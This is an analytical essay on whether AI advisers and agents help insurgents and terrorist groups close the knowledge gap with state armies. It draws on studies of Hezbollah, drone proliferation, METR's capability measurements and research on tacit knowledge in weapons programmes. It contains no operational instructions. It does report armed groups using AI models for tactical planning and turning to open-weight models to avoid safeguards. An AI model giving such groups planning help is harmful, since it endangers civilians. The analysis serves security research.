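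*The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle and Friedman, 2008), an earlier study of Hezbollah, places France's Maginot Line of 1940 at one end of the continuum, with troops in fixed positions who were meant to give up very little ground. The Viet Cong of 1965, who rarely held ground and hid among civilians, are at the other end. Most forces fall in between. When American troops defended Saudi Arabia in 1990, they planned to fall back gradually through a zone 80 miles deep, with fewer than 15 soldiers per square mile in the main coastal sector. A force can also move along the continuum, as the Viet Cong did in the Tet Offensive of 1968, when they and the North Vietnamese army captured the city of Hue and defended it for more than three weeks.

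Stephen Biddle thinks a group's internal politics increasingly decide how it fights, and that inferior weapons, the common explanation for guerrilla methods, matter less every year. CFR's *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle* singles out what the group believes it stands to lose and the strength of its institutions. Hezbollah, for example, regarded war with Israel as a threat to its existence. It also had an elected leadership council that appointed a secretary-general, and its officials' authority came more from their posts than from who they were.

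Institutions plausibly matter because, to hold ground, a group has to divide the work among specialised units that trust each other to do their part. A warlord who rules through personal loyalty has reason to fear a capable subordinate, much as the dictators in Talmadge's work fear their officers. When authority comes from the office, leaders can more safely let subordinates become good at fighting. High stakes matter because holding ground gets fighters killed, and they are more likely to accept that risk when defeat would destroy what they are fighting for.

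Biddle's evidence includes 137 interviews with participants in campaigns in Croatia, Israel, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia. His cases range from the Viet Cong and Hezbollah to the Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shia militia that fought American troops in Iraq, but they cover only a handful of wars. Causes are also hard to separate in a long war, because years of fighting can force a group to build institutions. The theory explains how groups choose to fight and does not predict who wins.

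### Hezbollah in 2006

The war began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah ambushed an Israeli patrol and captured two soldiers. It lasted 34 days. Biddle and Friedman interviewed 36 Israeli officers who took part. To avoid arguing over labels, they focused on behaviour that witnesses could observe, such as how long firefights lasted, how close the two sides came, whether Hezbollah counterattacked, and whether its fighters wore uniforms.

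Hezbollah's defenders often held their positions, whereas guerrillas usually leave before the enemy can bring up heavier weapons. At an outpost called Shaked, near the border, about 20 defenders fought for 12 hours, and all of them died without trying to withdraw or surrender. In the town of Bint Jbeil, Hezbollah fought pitched battles over more than four days. It also tried several times to retake lost positions, which makes little sense for a force that only wants to inflict casualties and escape.

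Most Hezbollah fighters wore uniforms, and from a distance they could look so much like Israeli infantry that some Israeli units hesitated to shoot. In one village, Israeli soldiers recognised seven fighters as the enemy only when someone noticed that one wore track shoes. Hezbollah used civilian houses as fighting positions, but most civilians had left the villages before the ground fighting began, so its fighters relied mainly on buildings and terrain for concealment.

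Hezbollah hid its positions so well that Israeli troops could rarely find them before its fighters opened fire, even from close by. The fighters seldom gave themselves away by shooting too early, and their mortar fire was accurate. These skills are central to the modern system. Iraq's Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of a large state army, had been consistently worse at hiding and preparing its positions in two wars with the United States.

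Hezbollah did other things badly. None of its counterattacks involved more than a platoon, a few dozen fighters at most, and none retook the intended ground. It seldom combined mortars with missiles and small arms against the same target. When Israeli troops outflanked a defensive line, the defenders usually withdrew or fought on facing the wrong way instead of forming a new line. Their rifle fire was inaccurate. Missile crews could hit vehicles several kilometres away, but some estimates put the share of missiles that hit anything as low as 8%.

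Hezbollah succeeded mostly at things that a small team can rehearse, or that a group can prepare over years in its own villages. Its failures mostly involved coordinating units or changing plans quickly in the middle of a battle, which armies build staffs and hold large exercises to do. Hezbollah had much more of the knowledge of a good sergeant than of a good brigade staff. It did have some organisational knowledge, since it had a chain of command, encrypted radios and command posts, and it moved some elite fighters to reinforce the central sector.

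Israel lost 119 soldiers and Hezbollah an estimated 650 to 750 fighters, about six for each Israeli soldier. Yet for its size Hezbollah inflicted more Israeli casualties than any of the Arab state armies had in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. That comparison makes Hezbollah look somewhat better than it was, since it was defending ground it had prepared for years, and Biddle notes that Israel's army had shifted its focus from conventional to irregular warfare. Biddle and Friedman also rely almost entirely on Hezbollah's opponents for what they know of its behaviour, and those opponents could see what it did but could only guess at its orders.

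In the foreword to Matthews's U.S. Army study of the war, Colonel Timothy Reese concludes that terrorist groups around the world can learn from conventional forces and exploit their weaknesses. The war shows that Hezbollah could do this, but Hezbollah had a generous sponsor, experience from a long earlier war, its own territory and unusually strong institutions. Few other groups have all four.

### How armed drones spread

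Drones have reached many groups that have none of Hezbollah's advantages. IEP counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, on IEP's Vision of Humanity website, explains that this count includes militaries as well as non-state actors and criminal networks, so the number of non-state groups is smaller than 565. But the total does include non-state actors that had no means of precision strike seven years earlier, according to Vision of Humanity's *behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*.

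The number of attacks is an even worse measure of how far drones have spread among such groups. Recorded strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, but the war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018. The count of groups also gives a militia that used one drone once the same weight as Ukraine, whose procurement agency supplied its forces with 2.4 million small drones in a year.

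Individual cases are better evidence. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 107 in 2021. There were 233 the year after, and another 260 in just the first six months of 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the twentyfold rise from 2020 to 2021 cannot have depended on advice from a chatbot. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in 2024, also began producing drones before ChatGPT came out, in 2019.

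Horowitz's theory helps to explain the speed. A commercial drone is cheap, and a group can use one without reorganising itself. The manufacturer has already solved the hardest engineering problems, so the buyer benefits from that knowledge without having to learn it. Two people can practise in a field, and the camera shows them at once whether they are improving. By comparison, Hezbollah usually could not coordinate mortars, missiles and infantry in a single defence, even after decades of fighting.

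Buying a drone is not the same as being able to use it against an army that jams signals and shoots back. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this is where wars contribute something that downloads do not. A group can get software or an AI model online, but in a conflict zone its members can learn tacitly how to use a technology under real conditions, get past countermeasures and fit it into their existing tactics. The argument is part of a larger one about whether wars that do not pit great powers against each other deserve more attention as a source of catastrophic risk. For terrorism they use a simple model:

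expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They expect the transfer of skills from war zones to affect mainly the success rate of attempts. If a group's chance of success rose from 2% to 4%, expected harm would double, even with the same number of attempts and the same damage per success. They think, with moderate confidence, that the rate is likely to rise in the near term and highly likely to rise as AI advances. These judgements don't cover how far it would rise.

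Kempkey and colleagues' recent examples only weakly support their argument. People linked to Latin American cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but drone attacks in Mexico had multiplied before those reports. Ukraine reportedly sent Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators, but according to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also cite figures showing that about 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, which fits their view but could equally reflect weak policing and plentiful weapons.

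The older cases support Kempkey and colleagues better. Hezbollah's missile crews and the IRA's engineers started with instructions and equipment, but became effective only after using them in a war. Even AI may spread partly in this way, since Boko Haram has reportedly received trainers to teach its members how to use it. But so far Kempkey and colleagues have traced only ordinary human skills from one conflict to another, not advanced AI capabilities.

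## Which parts of the knowledge gap could AI narrow?

A group with no sponsor, veterans or foreign fighters to teach it once had little to learn from except manuals and its own mistakes. Several security writers now argue that AI gives such a group something closer to an instructor, and so armed forces will lose part of their advantage.

### The case for erosion

The argument predates ChatGPT. Kreps (2021) observed in *Democratizing Harm* that a few years earlier only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could use AI in drones, cyberattacks and online information operations, and that cheap commercial AI was making these uses available to others. After chatbots arrived, writers also began to discuss AI as a source of advice. Brookings bases its warning about states' tactical advantage on one such use, estimating the people and weapons an assault would need, which is a job for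 staff in an army. A November 2024 commentary from the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, also argues that cheap and open AI disrupts the traditional balance of power between states and non-state groups.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, October 2025), a paper for the Israeli security institute JISS, makes the most direct claim about knowledge. It argues that AI and cyber tools raise the expertise of terrorists and guerrillas and so bring them closer to parity with the security forces they face.

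In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) draws an analogy to programming, where AI makes strong engineers stronger but also turns mediocre engineers into good ones and lets people with no training build things. Fishman expects something similar with violence, and considers improving the abilities of the least skilled as revolutionary as improving those of the most skilled. War on the Rocks published the article in March 2026, but Fishman wrote most of it in late 2024. Fishman also co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, as the article discloses.

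If AI helps weaker planners more than stronger ones, the knowledge gap narrows even when both sides use the same AI. Suppose an army staff produces a sound plan 80% of the time and an insurgent leadership 30% of the time. If AI raises these figures to 85% and 50%, the gap falls from 50 percentage points to 35.

*Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes how small gains might build on one another. In its hypothetical example, militants in Africa ambush a Russian convoy and capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. AI helps them find a Russian manual and an English video and translates both into Bambara, their language. They learn to use the gun, win more fights and capture more equipment, which AI also helps them use.

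The size of this effect depends on how many more weapons each captured weapon helps a group capture. If that number averages r, and r is below 1, a single weapon eventually becomes 1/(1 − r) weapons. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the total from about 1.4 to 2, which is useful but far from runaway growth. The total grows without limit only if r reaches 1, and r is held down by shortages of ammunition and spare parts and by armies learning to guard their convoys. Islamic State captured large quantities of tanks and anti-aircraft systems in 2014 and 2015, long before chatbots, but it had former Iraqi officers. AI would add most for a group without such people.

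These arguments are stronger together than any of them is alone. Much of what armies teach is public, but groups have struggled to find the right material, read it in their own language and apply it to their own situation. They often needed help from someone with skills they lacked. AI can now do much of that person's work at very little cost, which could help the least expert groups most.

The individual arguments are less developed. Kreps and Fishman write mostly about weapons and tools that contain AI, which a group could use without learning much. Brookings discusses planning in only one sentence, which is speculative. Siboni and Tsipsis assert greater parity in their introduction but don't measure it. They later describe AI's impact on Middle Eastern groups as evolutionary and not yet operationally relevant for physical attacks. That judgement may not hold elsewhere, since Juelich (2026)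 reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has integrated AI into combat and daily operations.

### Seven kinds of help

An army divides the work of finding, teaching and applying knowledge among several institutions. AI could do part of the work of each.

| Function | Who does it in an army | What AI can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining scattered information | Intelligence staff, lessons-learned archives | One answer drawn from many public documents | Secret and local facts; judging which source is right |
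| Translation | Linguists, liaison officers | Manuals and videos in the group's own language within minutes | Someone who can spot a wrong technical term |
| Tutoring | Schools, instructors | Explanations and exercises at the learner's level | Demonstration, supervised practice, an honest test |
| Troubleshooting equipment | Mechanics, technicians | Likely causes, and questions that narrow them down | Tools, spare parts, skilled hands |
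| Comparing plans | Battalion or brigade staff | Quick criticism, alternatives, rough estimates of supplies | Reliable facts about the enemy; rehearsal; a commander whom others obey |
| Reviewing failures | Observers at training centres, lessons-learned analysts | Structured questions; comparison of several accounts | Truthful witnesses; the enemy's side of the story; power to change habits |
| Writing or adapting software | Signals units, engineers, contractors | Working code, with tests and corrections | Hardware; trials against an enemy who jams signals |

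AI comes closest to replacing the institution in translation and software, because the product is text. A translator's work is done once a manual is in Bambara, whereas tutoring only prepares a driver for the kind of practice that the U.S. Army organised after its rollovers. Translation still has a weakness, because models have less text to learn from in a language like Bambara than in English or Russian, and a reader who needs the translation usually can't check it against the original.

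How far AI could narrow the information gap depends largely on whether it only collects what others already know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that much of the information that would help terrorists plan is already online, and that AI mainly organises it faster and fits it to the user. In a preface quoted in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), General Paul Funk, who once led the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command, suggests that AI may help jihadist groups most by exposing weaknesses in complex systems that nobody has yet noticed. A group that found one would do more than catch up, because it would know something its opponents did not. Funk offers this as a possibility, and the CSIS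 view fits better with what fighters have reported so far.

Comparing plans is the function closest to staff work. A model can detect within a minute that a plan allows fuel for the journey out but not the return. It can't verify that the bridge on the route still stands, and it will produce a confident estimate from whatever the commander types in. An army has an intelligence officer to question those inputs, but an insurgency may know its home district better than any intelligence officer does, so this kind of help would be most useful to it there.

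Reviewing a failure is even harder for a chatbot. Unlike the observers at Fort Irwin, it has only what the survivors choose to report, and they may blame a dead comrade. A partial review may still be better than none. According to Vision of Humanity, a former member of Islamic State West Africa Province recalled that the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send out smaller, better-coordinated units. This lesson, which an army officer would have learned in training, closely resembles the modern system that Biddle describes.

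### How an adviser differs from a manual

A manual covers the problems its author foresaw. A generator manual, for example, describes the machine as it left the factory, so someone whose generator contains parts from two other machines has to work out which pages still apply. A chatbot can ask what that particular generator sounds like, when it stops and what the user has already tried.

These questions can be very efficient. If a fault has sixteen equally likely possible causes and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those left, four questions are enough to find the cause. A printed fault chart works the same way, but only for a known machine with known faults.

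Dialogue also helps users discover mistakes that someone reading a page might discover only when the machine fails, because a chatbot can detect a misunderstanding in the user's next question. CSIS emphasises this exchange, in which AI suggests ideas and then advises on the problems that come up. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber on terrorist plots in 2025, in which AI sped up learning and planning and gave interactive, step-by-step guidance.

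The chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct than the user's. Users have to notice that an answer is wrong, or at least report accurately what happened when they followed it, and beginners are worst at both. If the fault is described wrongly at the start, every later answer can be sensible and still useless. Engineers usually test a manual's instructions before an army prints them, but nobody has tested a chatbot's answer about one user's unusual generator.

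Constant availability matters most to people who can't safely ask anyone else. IRA units had to send their engineers risky messages about faulty mortars, and a chatbot can replace some messages of that kind. But using a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it, which reading a printed manual did not. An open-weight model avoids that record, though it needs suitable equipment and may give worse answers.

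A chatbot is therefore more like an instructor on the telephone than one in the room. It can explain, ask questions and correct mistakes, but it relies on the learner's account of what is happening. It is still a real improvement on a manual, especially for someone with enough experience to describe a problem well.

### What agents add

Someone still has to act on a chatbot's answer, but an AI agent can carry out the steps itself if they take place on a computer. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. A group with no programmer could use an agent to do work it would otherwise have to hire someone to do.

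METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, on METR's earlier tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth if it continued for a year.

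An AI system that completes a task only half the time can still be useful if the user runs it more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A group can check a program for sorting radio messages by running it. Three plans for moving supplies through hostile country may all look reasonable, and the group can find out which is best only by trying them against an enemy.

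METR's results show a similar difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that requires judgement, and that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is military, so applying these results to an insurgency is an inference, but adapting software resembles the tasks at which agents are improving fastest, while comparing plans and reviewing failures are more like those at which they still struggle.

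Safeguards on the strongest models may also push an armed group towards a weaker, open-weight one. CSIS thinks the newest open models are probably not far behind the leading models. At METR's rate of improvement, a model seven months behind would have about a quarter of the leading models' horizon, or close to seven hours. That is still most of a skilled programmer's working day, and the group might otherwise have no skilled programmer.

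### Do knowledge and planning explain the death tolls?

The Breaking Defense article supports its case by comparing two pairs of attacks. By its count, the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting of December 2015 killed 14, and Islamic State's attacks in Paris three weeks earlier killed 130. The article attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all three.

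For Paris and San Bernardino, the number of attackers is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while ten men in three teams carried out the attacks in Paris. The Paris death toll was about 9.3 times as high, which one can split into two factors:

9.3 ≈ 5 (times as many attackers) × 1.9 (times as many deaths per attacker)

The split is crude, because ten people need more coordination than two, so some of what is attributed to numbers is due to planning. But a chatbot could not have provided the couple with eight more attackers, or with the support Islamic State gave the men in Paris. Most of those men had spent time with the organisation in Syria or Iraq, and a wider network helped with money, transport and places to hide.

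Luck and circumstance mattered too. The three teams in Paris had the same sponsor and were part of the same plan, yet one killed 90 people, another 39, and the third one. Since death tolls can vary that much within a single operation, a difference between two operations is weak evidence of what the attackers knew.

The other pair of attacks, the Oklahoma City and Boston bombings, better supports the Breaking Defense article's argument because each had two main perpetrators. The number of attackers therefore explains none of the difference, and knowledge plausibly explains much of it. But the Oklahoma City bombers had served in the U.S. Army, and the article lists military training among their sources, alongside manuals and a novel. The Boston bombers also had written instructions, from an al-Qaeda magazine. Since both groups had written information, some of the Oklahoma City bombers' advantage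 may have come from experience that no text would have provided.

Chance also affected the toll in Boston. The bombs killed three people, and the count of five includes two police officers who died as a result of the manhunt. More than 260 others were wounded. Medical teams were already at the finish line, several major hospitals were close by, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The death toll therefore depended on the quality of the medical response as well as on what the bombers knew.

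Another problem is that the article compares pairs chosen after the results were known. The Oklahoma City bombing was the deadliest attack by American citizens on American soil, so almost any other bombing looks unsuccessful beside it. A fairer test would compare attackers with similar numbers, training and support across many attempts, including failed ones.

According to CSIS, untrained people often fail to carry out attacks because of stress, inexperience, carelessness about secrecy or poor logistics. AI might help with logistics and prevent some errors of preparation, but it can do little about stress and can't supply experience. CSIS therefore expects AI to make lower-level actors modestly more competent, but not to cause a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. That also seems a better reading of the four cases, since AI could have given attackers like the Boston bombers some of what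 they lacked but replaced much less of the organisation behind the Paris attacks.

### Who can live with unreliable AI?

An army might reject a system that is right 70% of the time, while a terrorist group accepts it. Fishman writes that states hesitate over weapons that choose their own targets because they can be imprecise, a failure wastes an expensive system, and an attack on the wrong target has political, social and moral consequences. These concerns matter less to a group that is willing to attack civilians, uses cheap weapons and needs only a middling result to gain attention. Such a group can therefore make do with weaker open models.

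The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose that acting on an AI's answer gains B if the answer is right and costs C if it is wrong. With p as the chance that the answer is right, acting on it is worthwhile on average when

p > C / (B + C)

If an error harms an army nine times as much as a correct answer helps it, the army needs an AI that is right more than 90% of the time. An armed group needs only more than 50% accuracy if the harm and the benefit are equal for it. An army also has competent staff who can answer many of the same questions, so it gains less from each correct answer and has even more reason to wait for a reliable system.

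Fishman doubts that imprecise tools are ready to shift the front in Ukraine, where concealment and countermeasures are common, and worries mainly about their use in civilian settings. Tolerance of error may therefore help a group do more harm without making it any better able to match an army in battle.

Terrorist groups also tolerate failure less than their willingness to take risks suggests. CSIS says they are often conservative organisations, because a mistake can expose a network, waste scarce money or alienate supporters. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group whose methods work has little reason to try a new one. Fishman partly agrees, noting that many groups calibrate their violence carefully.

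A lower standard also doesn't guarantee that a group will adopt AI first. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, and dates its serious adoption to about 2010. Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism, criticise the common belief that extremists nearly always adopt technology faster than the security services.

Whether a group can tolerate an AI's errors depends largely on who they harm. A group may accept a clumsy translation or a mistake that harms strangers. But a member who asks about a dangerous piece of captured equipment needs the right answer as badly as an army engineer does, and usually has nobody to check it. "Trial and error can kill you," a former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). "AI gives you accuracy." This fighter valued AI because it seemed more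 reliable than trial and error, which suggests little tolerance for its mistakes.

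## Why does information so often fail to become a capability?

People learn most practical skills by trial and error, though this can kill a fighter. Several researchers who have studied terrorists and state weapons programmes doubt that better information can replace trial and error. Their work mostly predates capable AI and deals with manuals, websites and stolen designs, but it is still the main basis for doubting that AI will erode the knowledge advantage of armed forces.

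### Techne and mētis

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, uses two Greek words to explain why terrorists learn less online than people assume. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that can be set out in small, logical steps and is the same everywhere. Mētis is practical knowledge gained by doing. The distinction is close to the one between explicit and tacit knowledge, except that mētis also depends on place, so a man who has fought for years in the Afghan mountains may be helpless in a European city.

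Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo Bay detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. Kenney's summary of the fieldwork, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), gives several examples, including al-Qaeda's choice of pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group first chose two veterans of Afghan training camps and the war in Bosnia, but they struggled to learn English and needed help even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to manage in a Western country.

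Education did not make up for a lack of practice. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the necessary skills. None of the men who killed 52 people in London in 2005 was a doctor, but two had trained in Pakistan and all of them knew Britain well.

Kenney concluded that the internet spread techne and ideology effectively but taught practical skills poorly, and that this probably explained why al-Qaeda had made so little use of it for training. The cases are persuasive, but they are few and well known, and Kenney did not compare large numbers of people trained online with people trained in camps. Al-Qaeda may also have just been slow to adopt online training, as Fishman found it was with social media.

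The internet of 2010 also couldn't answer questions about a reader's own situation. Some of what Kenney counted as mētis, such as coping with a foreign language and its paperwork, is now among the things chatbots do best, but the need for manual skill has changed much less.

### When the design is not enough

Kenney's militants had little money and few experts. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, found a similar problem in the wartime American bomb project, which had plenty of both. Its physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos design laboratory because the work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

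In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb design. The Soviet team that set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by Mackenzie and Spinardi of their research.

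Tacit knowledge does not explain all of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the material while it recovered from the war. Britain is a better test, since several British scientists had worked on the American project. Britain still took longer than the Americans had and produced a significantly different design. Its few scientists remembered only parts of the work, so they could not replace the organisation that had done it.

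American laboratories later put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, the nearest thing in the study to an AI adviser. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had full design experience. But designers have an interest in saying that their judgement is still needed, and unlike an AI adviser, the programs could only calculate, not discuss a problem with the user.

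MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention. But they add that nothing in their research rules out people making a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems to be less of a barrier to making a crude weapon than a good one.

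Andrea and Mauro Gilli, scholars of military technology, extend the argument to conventional weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that weapons are now so complex that states find them much harder to imitate than in the past, despite globalisation and better communications. They compare China's attempt to match American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War.

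In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained why stolen designs are less useful than a thief might expect. They may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions that seem to make no sense, and they may not show how to fit the parts together. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one can ruin the weapon. Even if only a thousand components are vital, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal flaw, the weapon will be free of fatal flaws only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

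The Gillis chose China because, if espionage helps countries catch up in military technology, it should have done so easily there. China had foreign investment, enormous trade and an extensive spying effort. Yet by their account, its most advanced fighter engines were still exploding in ground tests as of 2019, although it had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade. The Gillis did not claim that China would be unable to catch up given enough time and effort.

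The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, in which a seller may willingly help a buyer set up production. Such cooperation may spread technology better than spying does. This is a fair criticism of their scope, but an advantage for cooperation would fit their view of knowledge, because a willing seller can send engineers as well as drawings.

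In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded, because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to build reliably and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Drone strikes have multiplied since then, which suggests that the argument has limits. Gilli's reasoning suited large military drones much better than the small commercial ones that armed groups could buy. Such groups rarely try to copy an advanced weapon, and instead look for something simpler that another organisation has already made to work.

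### Organisations that waste what they know

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University, attributes the problem more to organisations than to individuals. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she studied past state and terrorist weapons programmes and found that gathering information and experts did not guarantee success. Much depended on how a programme organised the work, who managed it and whether its members could talk to one another.

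A later book with the same main title compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses the book and includes a reply by Ouagrham-Gormley. The book distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could put into words, but that colleagues usually discover only by working beside them. The second consists of skills too complex or unconscious to describe, which people can pass on only through long collaboration. A chatbot has a better chance of conveying the first kind, because someone may have described it in a forum or video from which the model learned.

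Documents leave out a great deal even when their authors hide nothing. Egert mentions a scientific study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out but filled only eight journal pages. Organisations can also lose knowledge. In the early 2000s the American government struggled to reproduce a material it had once made for its own missiles, partly because the specialists had retired.

Secrecy made all of this worse. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned its programme, the Soviet Union had to hide the work, which raised costs and kept innovative teams from sharing what they had learned. Rigid planning and political interference encouraged some staff to fake results. Iraq favoured loyal party members over competent scientists. Aum lost practical know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Many of these problems resemble those Talmadge describes in coup-proofed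 armies. But freedom alone didn't help, since the South African programme had plenty and its director used it for personal gain.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist in the roundtable, objects that the book never precisely defines success. A programme can disappoint an army and still be extremely dangerous, and Hymans thinks the South African programme achieved the narrower task its government gave it. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that success means a tested weapon capable of causing mass casualties. By that standard, only two of the five programmes succeeded, the American and the Soviet. The standard is clear but high, and many violent groups would be satisfied with much less.

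Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was so bad. Ouagrham-Gormley credits some directors and political figures who found ways around the system. Good managers can make up for a poor structure, so it is hard to judge a programme from its organisation chart.

In early 2024 Ouagrham-Gormley did not think AI removed the barrier. According to the summary published by George Mason University (2024), new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. This part of the argument is now the most dated, because models have since become much better at solving the problems that arise while someone is using them.

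### What a group needs besides information

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a state would need to join the nuclear powers. Besides materials, the list includes several kinds of specialist, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. An insurgency usually wants something far more modest, but its needs are of similar kinds. Suppose it wants a radio network linking a dozen villages. A chatbot can explain radio to a beginner in an afternoon. The group also needs:

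- people who can run and repair the sets, and who won't leave next month
- money to buy equipment and pay the operators
- materials, including radios that work together
- practice, so that operators can pass a clear message when they are frightened
- discipline, so that they keep to the schedule and don't chat
- secrecy about where the operators live
- supply, because the batteries run out every week

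AI can help a little with most of these. It can draw up a budget or a schedule for replacing batteries, but it can't carry the batteries through a checkpoint or make a bored operator stay at the radio. CSIS says advanced operations also need trust and real-world experience, and concludes that AI may make planning more efficient but does not replace an organisation.

Some of these needs also conflict with one another, above all secrecy and practice. Kenney points out that militants have to practise to gain mētis, and that they risk surveillance or arrest each time they do. Some groups therefore let trainees fire a weapon only on the last day of a course. This protects the course, but the trainees never get to repeat what they have learned. Without practice, they make mistakes that watchful police can detect, so the precaution provides less security than it seems to. CSIS makes the same point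 about experiments, which help a group improve but give intelligence services more chances to find it.

An army hardly has this problem, because it can train openly at places like Fort Irwin. An insurgency with its own territory can practise fairly openly, although aircraft or informers may spot its camps. The problem is worst for a small cell in a well-policed city, which may have excellent instructions but nowhere to practise them.

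### A calculation with five steps

A hypothetical example shows how much better information is worth when a group also needs other things. Suppose an operation has five independent steps. A small group has a 0.3 chance of getting the knowledge it needs, 0.5 of finding the people and materials, 0.4 of having enough practical skill, 0.5 of staying undetected and 0.6 of coordinating everything on the day. The whole operation succeeds only if every step does:

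0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Suppose AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge from 0.3 to 0.9. In a more generous version, AI coaching also raises the members' practical skill from 0.4 to 0.6. The last column of the table is calculated for 20 such groups that each try once.

| Case | Knowledge | Practical skill | One group succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
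| No AI | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 30% |
| AI improves knowledge | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.4% | 67% |
| AI also improves skill | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.1% | 82% |

The same numbers support both worry about AI and scepticism about it. AI has made success three times as likely, or four and a half times with coaching. But the group still fails more than nine times in ten, and even perfect knowledge would give it only a 6% chance of success, because the probabilities of the other four steps multiply to 0.06.

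A police service that faces many such groups should worry about the last column, where the change is large. An army assessing whether one group has caught up with it should look at the second-to-last column, because a capability in the military sense requires reliability, and a group that fails 92% of the time doesn't have that.

The same help raises the chance of success much more for an organisation that is already good at the other four steps. If each of those steps has a 0.9 chance, raising knowledge from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from about 20% to 59%. The chance still triples, but the gain is 39 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the weak group. This is a reason to watch experienced insurgencies at least as closely as beginners, although they will seldom start with knowledge as low as 0.3.

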